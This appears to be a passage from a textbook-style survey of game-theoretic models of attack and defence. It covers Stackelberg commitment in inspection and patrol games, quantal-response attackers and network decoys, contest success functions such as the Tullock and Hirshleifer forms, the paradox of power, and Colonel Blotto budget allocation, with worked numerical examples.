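If she announces that she will visit slightly more than one day in four, and cannot go back on it, the factory expects to lose by dumping, so it complies. She then pays only for the visits and loses a little over 0.5 on average instead of 3.3. She visits about as often as before, so the improvement comes from the factory's changed response. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this kind of leadership as a natural part of the subject. The announcement has to be binding because once the factory complies, she could save money by skipping the visits. Bernhard von Stengel explained in a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, that when there are only a few visits to spread over time, commitment induces legal behaviour as long as some visits remain.

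In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy *x*, which may be mixed. The follower observes *x* and chooses an action *a* that maximises his own payoff *U*_F(*x*, *a*). The leader anticipates this and chooses the *x* that maximises her payoff *U*_L(*x*, *a*(*x*)), where *a*(*x*) is his best response. If several actions are equally good for the follower, analysts usually assume that he picks the one that is best for the leader, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual justification is that she can change her probabilities very slightly to make him strictly prefer that action.

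Commitment is particularly valuable when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose a town has one police patrol, which can watch either a jeweller or a clinic each night. A burglar who meets the patrol gains nothing and does no harm. Otherwise:

| | Burglar's gain | Town's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Jeweller** | 4 | 4 |
| **Clinic** | 2 | 12 |

If both choose at the same time, the patrol watches the jeweller with the probability *p* that makes the burglar indifferent, so 4(1 − *p*) = 2*p* and *p* = 2/3. The burglar tries the jeweller with the probability *b* that makes the town's average loss the same wherever it sends the patrol, so 12(1 − *b*) = 4*b* and *b* = 3/4. The town then loses 3 a night on average.

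If the town instead commits publicly to watching the jeweller 65 per cent of the time, the burglar expects 1.4 from the jeweller and 1.3 from the clinic. He therefore always tries the jeweller, and the town loses only 1.4 a night. By guarding the jeweller slightly less, the town has steered him away from the clinic, which it cares about most. This would not work in the simultaneous game, because if the burglar always went to the jeweller, the patrol would go there every night and he would switch to the clinic.

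A leader who may randomise is never worse off for committing first, provided ties go in her favour, because she can always announce the strategy she would have used in the simultaneous game. In a zero-sum game, she does equally well either way. Wang and Shroff (2019) use this equivalence in *Proactive Network Defense with Game Theory* to solve the commitment and simultaneous games with one calculation. If the town lost only 2 when the burglar robbed the clinic, the game would be zero-sum. The town would then lose 1.33 a night whether it committed or not, because the burglar's preferred target would always be the worst one for the town and steering him would not help.

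### Security games in the field

Security agencies have used leader-follower games to plan patrols since 2007. Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, built most of the early systems. Wang and Shroff list uses by the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service, and in wildlife protection.

| User | What the system randomised | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
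| **Los Angeles airport police** | Checkpoints on the access roads and dog patrols in the terminals | Simulations and officers' judgement |
| **US air marshals** | Which flights the marshals board | Simulations and the service's own judgement |
| **US Coast Guard** | Where and when boats patrol a port, and what they do there | Patrol records and mock attackers' assessments, before and after |
| **Wildlife rangers** | Patrol routes through reserves | Counts of snares and other signs of poaching |

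None of this evidence shows how many attacks the systems prevented. Terrorist attacks on airports and ports are so rare that years without one would be likely under any schedule. The simulations mostly use the same payoffs and the same kind of attacker as the program that produced the schedule, so they can show that the schedule does better in the game than uniform random patrols, but not that the game describes real attackers. The Coast Guard's mock attackers judged the patrols in Boston a stronger deterrent after the change. This is better evidence because they were people looking at real boats, although they did not risk prison or death.

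Poaching is common enough to measure, and in a controlled trial in Uganda, rangers found more signs of it per kilometre walked in areas that a model had rated high-risk than in those rated low-risk. This supports the forecasts but does not show that the patrols reduced poaching. Rangers find snares only where they walk, so a fall in the number found may mean less poaching or a worse search.

Another weakness of the classic security game is that it has one attacker hitting one target, with values that add up. Wang and Shroff constructed a network of 20 nodes in which adding the separate values of one pair of nodes gives a loss of 78, but the true loss is 238 because losing both splits the network. For a second pair, the added values give 150 and the true loss is 142. The defender should protect the first pair 34 per cent of the time according to the added values, but 63 per cent according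 to the true ones.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Real burglars and terrorists do not calculate best responses to a patrol's published odds, but the town's plan relies heavily on the burglar noticing that 1.4 is more than 1.3.

Quantal response is the usual way to model a fallible attacker. He chooses better options more often, but not always. In the standard version, he picks option *j* with probability

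e^(*λU*_j) ÷ Σ_k e^(*λU*_k)

where *U*_j is his expected payoff from option *j*, the sum runs over all his options, and *λ* here measures how reliably he picks the better ones. At *λ* = 0 he chooses at random, and as *λ* grows he approaches a perfect best response. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium on this rule in 1995.

If *λ* = 2, the burglar facing a 65 per cent patrol tries the jeweller only 55 per cent of the time and the clinic 45 per cent. The town then loses 4.3 a night, three times its forecast and more than in the simultaneous game. Against this burglar, the town should watch the jeweller about 46 per cent of the time, which reduces the loss to 2.4. If he turns out to be a perfect calculator, the town loses 2.2 a night under this more cautious plan instead of 1.4.

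In experiments with people, defences based on quantal response have done better than defences that assumed perfect attackers. In a typical design from Tambe's group, volunteers recruited online saw eight gates, each with a reward, a penalty and a stated chance of meeting a guard, and chose one to attack. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Best Response* that such experiments typically put *λ* between 0.5 and 2. A modeller cannot carry these values over to another game unchanged, because they depend on the units of payoff, and doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling *λ*. Real attackers may also behave differently from volunteers playing for small sums, since a terrorist cell, for example, may plan for months. A rival method called MATCH limits the harm that the attacker's mistakes can do to the defender, without trying to predict those mistakes. It can do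 better than quantal response when the estimate of *λ* is poor.

Rahman and colleagues applied quantal response to decoys in computer networks. The defender chooses the odds of placing a decoy at each node, and the attacker sees the odds but not the actual placement. Their smaller network has five computer systems and three physical devices, each with a real published flaw. The larger one has 16 nodes because it includes duplicates, such as backup servers. They derived the payoffs from two versions of a standard severity score for software flaws. The defender's utilities were as follows, with numbers closer to zero being better:

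| Decoy plan | 8 nodes, v2 scores | 8 nodes, v3 scores | 16 nodes, v2 scores | 16 nodes, v3 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread evenly at random** | −75.52 | −87.00 | −84.45 | −97.75 |
| **All on the most valuable node** | −88.88 | −106.53 | −92.88 | −107.00 |
| **Best against a perfect attacker** | −52.10 | −48.94 | −63.09 | −76.92 |
| **Best against a quantal attacker (*λ* = 2)** | −54.23 | −49.88 | −65.51 | −77.28 |

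Concentrating the decoys on one node was the worst plan in every case, because the attacker went elsewhere. In the last two rows, each plan faces the attacker it was designed for, so the rows don't compare the plans directly. When Rahman and colleagues tested both plans against the same quantal attackers, the quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender had assumed the wrong *λ*, but on the 16-node network with v3 scores its advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points.

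The perfect-attacker plan fell short because it made five nodes exactly equally attractive and assumed the attacker would choose the one that suited the defender. A quantal attacker instead spreads his attacks evenly over all five. This lowered the defender's result by about half a point with v3 scores. With v2 scores, the tied nodes differed much more in value to the defender, and the result was about −80 instead of the forecast −63. Shifting the odds slightly to break the ties does not solve this problem, because a fallible attacker hardly notices such small differences.

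Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46 to 175 per cent, but these come from separate runs that rescaled the payoffs for each setting, so they are not comparable with the utilities in the table. The quantal plan did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against attackers who concentrated on a single best target. The study is good evidence that relying on favourable ties is risky, but because all the attackers were simulated, it is not good evidence that real intruders follow the quantal formula.

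### Hiding the defence or showing it

As in Williams's example of the two installations, a defender who randomises can usually publish her odds but should hide the outcome of the draw. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*. Two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. The attacker may use either route or both. Each attack she misses gives him 3 and her −1, while each attack she detects gives him −1 and her 1. If he can see the sensor, he uses only the other route and her payoff is −1. If he knows only that each route is equally likely to have the sensor, an attack by either route is worth 1 to him on average, so he uses both. She then catches one attack and misses the other, for a payoff of 0. Her payoff is also 0 if they choose simultaneously, so publishing the odds does not lower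 her payoff, while revealing the sensor's location lowers it by 1.

The same reasoning applies to the standard example, where the defender can choose an uneven division at random and needs to keep only that choice secret.

A firm benefits from showing attackers its defences when they are strong enough to deter. In the example from Ebel and Mitra, the firm that spends 6.9 has no further losses, but only because the attacker knows how secure its system is. If he still believed that each attempt had a 75 per cent chance of success, he would make about 1.9 attempts and have a 17 per cent chance of succeeding, which would cost the firm another 1.7. A firm with weak defences would rather say nothing, but if attackers expect every well-protected firm to prove its strength, they will take silence as a sign of weakness. The proof must also convince attackers without showing them how to get in, as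 when an outside auditor certifies the result of a test but does not publish the details.

A defender can also mislead the attacker about which target matters. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who knows which of several sites holds the real asset and an attacker who does not. At each step, the attacker moves across a map while the defender reinforces one site, and the attacker can see which one. Resources sent to a decoy can't protect the real asset, but they may send the attacker the wrong way and give the defender more time.

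The attacker knows the defender's strategy and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, to infer which site is real. Suppose there are two sites, equally likely to be real. If she always reinforces the real one, her first move reveals it. If she reinforces it 80 per cent of the time, he becomes 80 per cent sure of the site he sees her reinforce. If she splits her moves evenly, he learns nothing, but half her resources go to the decoy. Pan and colleagues calculate the best balance for the whole game. In their solution, the defender uses decoys only when the delay is worth more to her than the resources she gives up.

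## Choosing the rule that turns effort into victory

An attacker who puts 12.5 units at a site against the defender's 10 can still lose. A contest success function is the rule that turns the two sides' efforts into their chances of winning. The modeller has to choose one before solving the standard example, and the choice can matter as much as the budgets.

### Three rules for a single contest

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the most widely used rule in 1980 to study lobbying for favours such as monopolies. If the two sides commit efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first wins with probability

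*p*₁ = *x*₁^*m* ÷ (*x*₁^*m* + *x*₂^*m*)

This is called the ratio form because each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the efforts. The exponent *m* sets how strongly an advantage in effort affects that chance. At *m* = 1 the form becomes the lottery rule, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as if each unit of effort were a raffle ticket.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a rule that depends on the difference between the efforts:

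*p*₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)))

Here *k* plays the part of *m*. As either parameter grows without limit, the rule approaches the highest-bid rule, under which the side that commits more wins for certain. Economists call this an all-pay auction, since the loser pays too. Lanchester's equations of combat have the same property. The larger side's chances under each rule are:

| | 100 against 50 | 10 against 5 | 12.5 against 10 | 100 against 0 |
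|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery rule (*m* = 1)** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1 |
| **Ratio form, *m* = 3** | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Difference form, *k* = 0.04** | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| **Highest-bid rule** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rules almost agree when 100 units face 50. They disagree when both forces are a tenth of that size, because the ratio is still two to one but the difference has shrunk from 50 to 5. A modeller who uses the difference form therefore has to set *k* for a particular unit of effort and scale of contest.

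Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form. First, under it, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all. In real conflicts, a side that surrenders often keeps something, since even an unopposed victor has trouble finding and extracting all the spoils. Second, soldiers expect the greatest gain when their force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form is steepest at that point, but under the ratio form with *m* = 3, a side facing 100 units gets rising returns only up to 79 units, and with *m* at or below 1 its returns diminish from the start. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suits contests with refuges, poor information and victors who tire.

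If the sides' units are not equally effective, the simplest adjustment is to multiply each side's effort by a weight for effectiveness before applying either rule. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a common alternative that applies the weight after raising effort to the power *m*. With *m* = 3, a side with 50 units would need a weight of 8 to match a side with 100, instead of the 2 it would need if the weight were applied first. A modeller who borrows a weight from another study therefore has to check which version it used. The paper also gives a rule that allows for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. If the constant is 50 and *m* = 1, a side with 100 units against 50 wins half the time, loses a quarter of the time and draws the rest.

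### When each side chooses its effort

If the two sides can keep what they do not spend, unlike in the standard example, each has to decide how much effort the prize deserves. Suppose that it is worth *V* to both sides, and that a unit of effort costs the first side *c*₁ and the second *c*₂. Under the lottery rule, the first side's payoff is

*Vx*₁ ÷ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*₁*x*₁

It should add effort until the last unit gains only what it costs. The same holds for the second side, so in equilibrium

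*Vx*₂ ÷ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁ and *Vx*₁ ÷ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *c*₂/*c*₁, so the first side's chance of winning is *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). A defender who pays half as much per unit as the attacker wins two times in three. If the prize is worth 100 and the unit costs are 1 for the defender and 2 for the attacker, the defender commits 22.2 units and the attacker commits 11.1, so each spends 22.2.

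If the unit costs are equal but the values differ, the same steps give *x*₁/*x*₂ = *V*₁/*V*₂, and the first side wins with probability *V*₁/(*V*₁ + *V*₂). With a unit cost of 1 and values of 400 and 100, the efforts are 64 and 16, and the high-value side wins with probability 0.8. A budget matters here only if it is smaller than what its owner would otherwise spend. If the low-value side had 10 units, it would commit them all, the high-value side would cut its effort to 53, and the high-value side's probability of winning would rise to 0.84.

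A lower cost of effort affects a side's odds in the same way as a higher value placed on the prize. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that a modeller can convert unequal costs or effectiveness into unequal values by rescaling the payoffs. This also works for the lottery rule. If both sides valued the prize at 400 and the second paid four times as much per unit of effort, the efforts would again be 64 and 16. An observer could tell the two cases apart only by what the sides spent. Both would spend 64 if their costs differed, but the second would spend only 16 if their values differed.

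Hirshleifer worked out the contest with values of 400 and 100 under the difference form, with *k* = 0.04. The high-value side commits 65.8 units of effort, the low-value side commits none, and the high-value side wins with probability 0.933. An extra unit of effort raises the low-value side's chance of winning by *kp*₁*p*₂, which is at most *k*/4, or one percentage point. For a prize worth 100, that increase is worth at most 1, which is what the unit costs, so the low-value side never gains by committing effort. The high-value side values the prize four times as much, so it adds effort until *p*₁*p*₂ falls to 1/16, which happens when its probability of winning reaches 0.933.

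Under the highest-bid rule, no fixed pair of efforts is an equilibrium, because each side wants either to outbid the other slightly or to drop out. The low-value side will never bid more than 100, so its opponent can make sure of a payoff of 300 by bidding 100. In equilibrium, the high-value side picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The low-value side bids nothing three times in four and otherwise does the same. The results for the three rules are:

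| | Average efforts | High-value side's chance | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery rule** | 64 and 16 | 0.80 | 256 and 4 |
| **Difference form, *k* = 0.04** | 65.8 and 0 | 0.93 | 307 and 7 |
| **Highest-bid rule** | 50 and 12.5 | 0.88 | 300 and 0 |

Under the rule that the larger effort always wins, the weaker side still has a one-in-eight chance of winning, because the stronger side tries to save effort and sometimes commits too little.

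The ratio form can never produce peace or surrender. If neither side made any effort, either could raise its chance of winning from a half to certainty with a tiny effort. If only one side made an effort, it could cut that effort almost to nothing and still win, which would tempt the other back in. Under the difference form, peace is possible when both sides value the prize at no more than 4/*k*. With *k* = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each, neither side makes an effort and each expects a payoff of 50. Under the lottery rule, each would spend 25 for the same even chance.

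For other values, the difference form leads to random strategies, a case Hirshleifer left unsolved. Ewerhart proved that the equilibrium is always unique and has one of four types: peace, surrender, "insurgency" and war. In an insurgency, the stronger side commits a fixed force, while the weaker side sometimes does nothing and otherwise attacks with an even larger force. In a war, both sides randomise. Giving up remains sensible even when luck plays very little part. According to *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025), as *k* grows, the probability that the weaker of two sides stays out approaches (*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*V*₁. With values of 400 and 100, this limit is three in four, the same probability as under the highest-bid rule.

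### The paradox of power

Resources usually have other uses besides fighting. In a model that Hirshleifer published in 1991, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the fighting decides how they share what both have produced. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. Each side *i* has resources *R*_i = *E*_i + *F*_i, where *E*_i goes to production and *F*_i to fighting, and joint income is

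*I* = *A*(*E*₁^(1/*s*) + *E*₂^(1/*s*))^*s*

where *A* measures productivity and *s* how much the two sides' work complements each other. In the simplest case both equal 1, and joint income is just *E*₁ + *E*₂.

Suppose the sides have 100 and 50 units of resources and share their joint income by the ratio form. Moving a unit from production to fighting reduces joint income by 1, but each side bears only its own share of that loss. The side with the smaller share therefore loses less by fighting, and it keeps adding effort until the shares are equal. At *m* = 1, both sides put 37.5 units into fighting, which is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources and three-eighths of the richer side's. Each ends up with an income of 37.5, although one began with twice as much as the other.

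Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power: the poorer side fights harder and improves its relative position. It weakens as conflict becomes more decisive, because the poorer side runs out of resources to add:

| | Richer side's fighting | Poorer side's fighting | Final incomes | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***m* = 1** | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 1.0 |
| ***m* = 3** | 55.7 | 50 | 25.7 and 18.6 | 1.4 |
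| ***m* = 6** | 60.0 | 50 | 30.0 and 10.0 | 3.0 |

With these resources, the richer side increases its two-to-one lead only if *m* is above about 4.3. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) uses the same reasoning to explain why political contests often redistribute income from rich to poor. The paradox requires a productive alternative to fighting and a joint income to fight over. The standard example has neither, so the attacker can't make up for his smaller budget by fighting harder.

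The same three economists had earlier tested the model in the laboratory, in 24 experiments with 279 people reported in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998). Choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to the cooperative solution, in which the pair would fight less and earn more together. The results also supported the paradox of power. People drifted somewhat towards cooperation. The drift was stronger among those who kept the same partner than among those who changed partners every round, and stronger by the sixteenth round than over the whole session, which suggests that some pairs were learning to trust each other.

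These experiments are good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the model when they know the rule. But the experimenters set the decisiveness of the conflict, so the results can't show how decisive real conflicts are. In simpler contests under the lottery rule, laboratory subjects also depart from equilibrium, usually by spending more than the theory predicts, so the predicted efforts of 64 and 16 may be too low.

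### Fighting that damages the prize

So far, the prize has kept its value however hard the sides fought for it. A siege can ruin the city that the attacker wants. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, a study first released in 2021, add this to a contest under the highest-bid rule. A territory is worth *V* to both sides at the start, and each unit of the attacker's effort destroys *δ* of it. With unit costs of *c*_a for the attacker and *c*_d for the defender, and provided that attacking costs at least as much as defending, the attacker wins with probability

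(*c*_d/*δ*²) × [*δ* + *c*_a ln(*c*_a/(*c*_a + *δ*))]

If both unit costs are 1, this gives:

| Damage per unit of attack | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| **Almost none** | 0.50 |
| **0.5** | 0.38 |
| **1** | 0.31 |
| **2** | 0.23 |

Extra effort costs the attacker more and also damages what he hopes to win, while the defender's effort does no such damage. The attacker therefore puts in less effort and sometimes does not attack at all. Even at equal costs, the defender is more than twice as likely to win as the attacker if each unit of attack does at least as much damage as it costs to mount. Strategists usually explain the advantage of defence by the attacker's long supply lines and the difficulty of holding seized land, and Betto and Thomas offer the damage caused by attacking as a further reason.

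The result depends on what the attacker wants. It applies to an invader who means to keep the territory, but not to the raiders in Merkle's Dinero example, who wanted spectacular explosions, so the damage was part of the prize.

Damage can also favour the side with higher costs, although lower costs usually bring success. In another of Betto and Thomas's examples, one side has higher costs than its opponent at every level of effort that either would choose, yet only that side has a positive expected payoff. Its costs rise more slowly at high levels of effort, so it bids high more often, and those bids reduce the prize's value so much that its opponent participates less. A subsidy that lowers a side's costs could even leave that side worse off.

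### Reasons for preferring one rule

One way to choose is to decide which general properties the rule should have. The economist Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that five conditions lead to a single family of rules. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists them, and in plain terms they are:

- The chances of winning lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
- More effort raises a side's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
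- Only effort counts, so if two sides swapped efforts they would swap chances.
- If some contestants drop out, the chances of the rest keep the same proportions.
- The efforts of those who are not taking part make no difference.

Every rule that meets these conditions has the form *f*(*x*₁) ÷ (*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + …), where *f* is an increasing function. One more condition determines *f*. The rule must be the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number should leave the odds unchanged, or the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort should.

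The last two of the five conditions rule nothing out when there are only two sides, as in most attacker-defender models, so other rules also qualify, including one based on the normal distribution. The third condition fails whenever one side has a built-in advantage, such as higher ground, unless the modeller first converts that advantage into extra effort.

The question about scale is more useful in practice. Hwang compares three contests: two fighters against one, 1,001 against 1,000, and 2,000 against 1,000. The difference form gives the larger side the same chance in the first two, and the ratio form gives it the same chance in the first and third. Most people would probably find the difference form's result odd, since one extra fighter hardly matters among two thousand. Hwang constructed a rule with an extra parameter that covers both forms and the cases between them.

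A modeller can also choose the rule by considering how luck affects performance. Suppose each side's performance depends on effort and luck, and the better performance wins. If luck multiplies effort, a suitable distribution of luck produces the ratio form, and if luck is added to effort, another distribution produces the difference form. A large *m* or *k* means that luck has little effect.

The lottery rule has an especially simple origin of this kind. Jia and colleagues describe research tournaments in which each unit of effort produces one independent trial and the best result wins. If a firm runs 100 trials and its rival runs 50, each of the 150 results is equally likely to be the best, so the firm wins with probability 2/3. The same reasoning would apply to an attacker and a defender who search at random for the same hidden flaw, if whoever finds it first wins, but not to a contest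 in which the units have to work together, as soldiers in a line of battle do.

### Estimating the rule from data

Hwang estimated the rules from records of battles. For 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, with each side's strength measured by its number of troops, the best exponent for the ratio form was 0.70. For 188 observations from the Second World War, the best exponent was 3.42. A two-to-one advantage would give the stronger side a 62 per cent chance of winning with the first exponent and a 91 per cent chance with the second.

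The gap is too large to be sampling error, but it does not prove that war became more decisive, because the later data use "combat power", a broader measure than the number of troops. If headcounts leave out training, weapons and terrain, the effects of those factors look like luck in the earlier data and lower the estimated exponent.

The ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles better than the difference form. It correctly predicted 67.6 per cent of the 315 outcomes, about seven more than the difference form, which predicted 65.4 per cent. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative. The Second World War records don't allow the same comparison because they give only the ratio of the two sides' strength.

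Jia and colleagues explain why such estimates are difficult. Researchers rarely observe effort directly, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Effort also responds to how the contest is going, so the result partly causes the effort that is supposed to explain it. In a study of professional basketball, Jia dealt with this by dropping every game in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, since coaches then rest their best players. Jia also dropped games after March 31, when some teams already knew their final standing and had less reason to try. Similar corrections are harder to make for armies and burglars, because a side that expects to lose often avoids the contest and leaves no record.

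Even good data may not show which rule is right. Two studies in the 1960s compared the difference form with a similar form based on the normal distribution and reached opposite conclusions. A later survey concluded that telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. Jia and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which compare how probable the observed results are under each rule. These methods use the data more fully, but they can't fill the gaps left by contests that never took place.

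Battle records come from cases in which both sides chose to fight, but the ratio and difference forms disagree most about a side that commits nothing. This gap in the evidence matters most for deterrence. A modeller who wants to know whether an attacker will stay away should therefore solve the game under both forms, even if one fits the battle records slightly better.

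## Dividing a budget among many separate targets

A contest success function determines what happens at one site, but in the standard example each side also has to divide its units among ten sites. Kovenock and Roberson show that if units have a price and neither side has a limit, each side can treat every site as a separate contest, provided that values and costs both add up across sites. Under a fixed budget, the sites can no longer be treated separately, because a unit used at one is unavailable at the others.

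The usual model of this problem is Borel's Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides secretly divide fixed budgets among *n* sites. The stronger side has a budget of *S* and the weaker side has *W*. The side that commits more to a site wins it (the highest-bid rule), leftover units are worth nothing, and both sides want to win as many sites as possible.

### Why no fixed division is safe

An attacker who knows that the defender has put 10 units at each site can, as before, outbid her at four of them. An uneven division only helps him. Her four least defended sites never hold more than 40 units in total, so his 50 can always take at least four. If she put 20 units at each of five sites and none at the others, he could take the five empty sites with very few units and two of the guarded ones with the rest.

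The attacker also has to be unpredictable. If he always sent 12.5 units to the same four sites, she could put 13 at each of them and hold all ten. If he spread 5 units everywhere, her even division would beat him at every site. The game therefore has no equilibrium in fixed divisions unless the stronger side has at least *n* times the weaker side's budget. She can then match his whole force at every site, which is enough if she wins ties.

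### The solution for unequal budgets

Borel solved the Colonel Blotto game for three sites and equal budgets. Gross and Wagner, in a 1950 RAND memorandum, extended this to any number of sites and also solved the two-site game for unequal budgets. Their two-site solution remained the state of the art for over fifty years, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey for control engineers. *The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) then solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more sites.

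Roberson's main result applies when *W*/*S* is greater than 2/*n*. In every equilibrium:

- The stronger side picks the amount for each site at random between 0 and 2*S*/*n*, with every amount equally likely.
- The weaker side sends nothing to a given site with probability 1 − *W*/*S*, and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way.
- The weaker side wins, on average, a share *W*/(2*S*) of the sites, which is half the budget ratio.

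In the standard example, *W*/*S* is 1/2, which is greater than 2/*n* at 1/5, so the result applies. The defender puts between 0 and 20 units at each site. The attacker leaves each site empty half the time, never sends more than 20 units to any site, and wins 2.5 of the ten sites on average.

Neither side can do better. If the defender's amount at a site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, an attacker who sends *x* units there wins with probability *x*/20. Each unit therefore adds a twentieth of a site to his expected wins wherever he sends it, up to 20 per site, so his 50 units win 2.5 sites on average. A site where the defender puts *y* units survives with probability 1/2 + *y*/40, because the attacker sends nothing there half the time and otherwise she wins with probability *y*/20. Wherever she puts her 100 units, again up to 20 per site, they save an average of 2.5 sites in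 addition to the five he leaves alone on average.

The hard part is that the defender's ten random amounts must total exactly 100 every time, while each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A major part of Roberson's proof shows that suitable draws always exist. In the standard example, the defender can group the sites into five pairs. For each pair, she draws a random number between 0 and 20, puts that many units at one site and puts the rest of the pair's 20 units at the other.

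The attacker picks five sites at random and treats two of them as a pair in the same way, which uses 20 units. He divides another 30 units among the other three. He draws a number *u* between 0 and 20 and sends *u* units to the first site. He sends *u* + 10 units to the second, or *u* − 10 if *u* is above 10, and the rest to the third. A draw of 6 gives 6, 16 and 8.

If the attacker saw the result of the defender's draw, he could take at least five sites, because the smaller amounts in the five pairs add up to less than 50.

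Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's behaviour a "guerilla warfare" strategy because it abandons some sites at random to compete seriously at others. The side that valued the prize less behaved in the same way in the single contest under the highest-bid rule, where it stayed out three times in four. Units have no price in the Blotto game, but their scarcity has a similar effect. Budgets of 100 for the defender and 50 for the attacker lead to exactly the same distribution of commitments at each site as ten separate contests in which each unit costs 1 and the site is worth 40 to the defender and 20 to the attacker.

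The result also holds for sites of different values, provided that at least three sites share each value. If the two sides disagree about what the sites are worth, the model may not give a single prediction. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, found ranges of such cases that have several equilibria with different payoffs.

### The same game under the lottery rule

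In 1958 Friedman, who was studying advertising budgets, solved the game with the lottery rule at each site. In equilibrium, each side divides its budget in proportion to the value of the sites and does not randomise. In the standard example, the defender puts 10 units at each site and the attacker puts 5. The attacker therefore wins each site with probability 5/15, and wins 3.3 sites on average.

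An even division is safe under this rule because returns diminish at each site. At a site defended by 10 units, the attacker's first 5 units raise his chance of winning from zero to 33 per cent, and the next 5 raise it only to 50 per cent. Sending 12.5 units to each of four sites would win him all four under the highest-bid rule, but only 2.2 on average under this one. Secrecy does not help the defender, since the attacker would still send 5 units everywhere if he could see her whole arrangement.

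| | Highest-bid rule | Lottery rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender's units at each site** | Random, 0 to 20 | 10 |
| **Attacker's units at each site** | None half the time, otherwise random, 0 to 20 | 5 |
| **Sites the attacker wins** | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| **Sites he wins if he sees an even division first** | 4 | 3.3 |

The lottery rule suits the weaker side better when both sides hide their choices. If the attacker can scout the sites beforehand, the highest-bid rule suits him better. A modeller who is unsure which rule applies and whether the attacker can see the defences therefore can't tell which rule is the more cautious assumption.

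### Larger gaps and extra sites

Half the budget ratio does not depend on the number of sites, but this simple formula fails when the gap between the budgets is large. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to the original article, gives the weaker side's share when *W*/*S* is between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/*n*:

2/*n* − 2*S*/(*n*²*W*)

Suppose the defender has 100 units to divide among ten sites. An attacker with 15 units wins 0.67 sites on average, compared with the 0.75 that the simple formula gives, and an attacker with 12 units wins 0.33 instead of 0.6. An attacker with 10 units or fewer wins nothing, because the defender can put 10 at every site.

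As the gap grows, the weaker side concentrates on fewer and fewer sites until it can't concentrate any further. The attacker with 15 units could not reach the top of the defender's range, 20 units, even if he sent everything to one site.

An attacker in this position gains if there are more sites to fight over:

| Number of equal sites | Share won with 50 units against 100 | Share won with 5 units against 100 |
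|---|---|---|
| **3** | 22.2% | 0 |
| **4** | 25% | 0 |
| **10** | 25% | 0 |
| **20** | 25% | 0 |
| **25** | 25% | 1.6% |
| **30** | 25% | 2.2% |
| **40** | 25% | 2.5% |
| **50** | 25% | 2.5% |

*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) adds a first stage in which the players can open new battlefields. In equilibrium, the strong player never does so, and the weak player does so only if the gap in resources exceeds a threshold. New battlefields spread the strong player's forces more thinly, so the weak player more often meets a force smaller than its own.

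The table shows that adding sites stops helping an attacker past a threshold. The attacker with 50 units gains nothing from a fifth site or any after it. The attacker with 5 units wins nothing at 20 sites and 2.5 per cent of the total at 40, but further sites do not raise his share, which at 50 sites is worth 1.25 sites. New sites help an attacker only if they matter to the defender, because she can leave a worthless one empty and keep her units where they were. Under the lottery rule, adding sites would not change the weaker attacker's share, because 5 units against 100 win 4.8 per cent at any number of sites.

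Many later models avoid these complications by using the General Lotto game, in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average. The weaker side's share is then *W*/(2*S*) for every budget ratio and any number of sites. An average budget is reasonable for a patrol force that deploys every day and can save on quiet days for busy ones, but less so for a single battle, where neither side can commit units it doesn't have.

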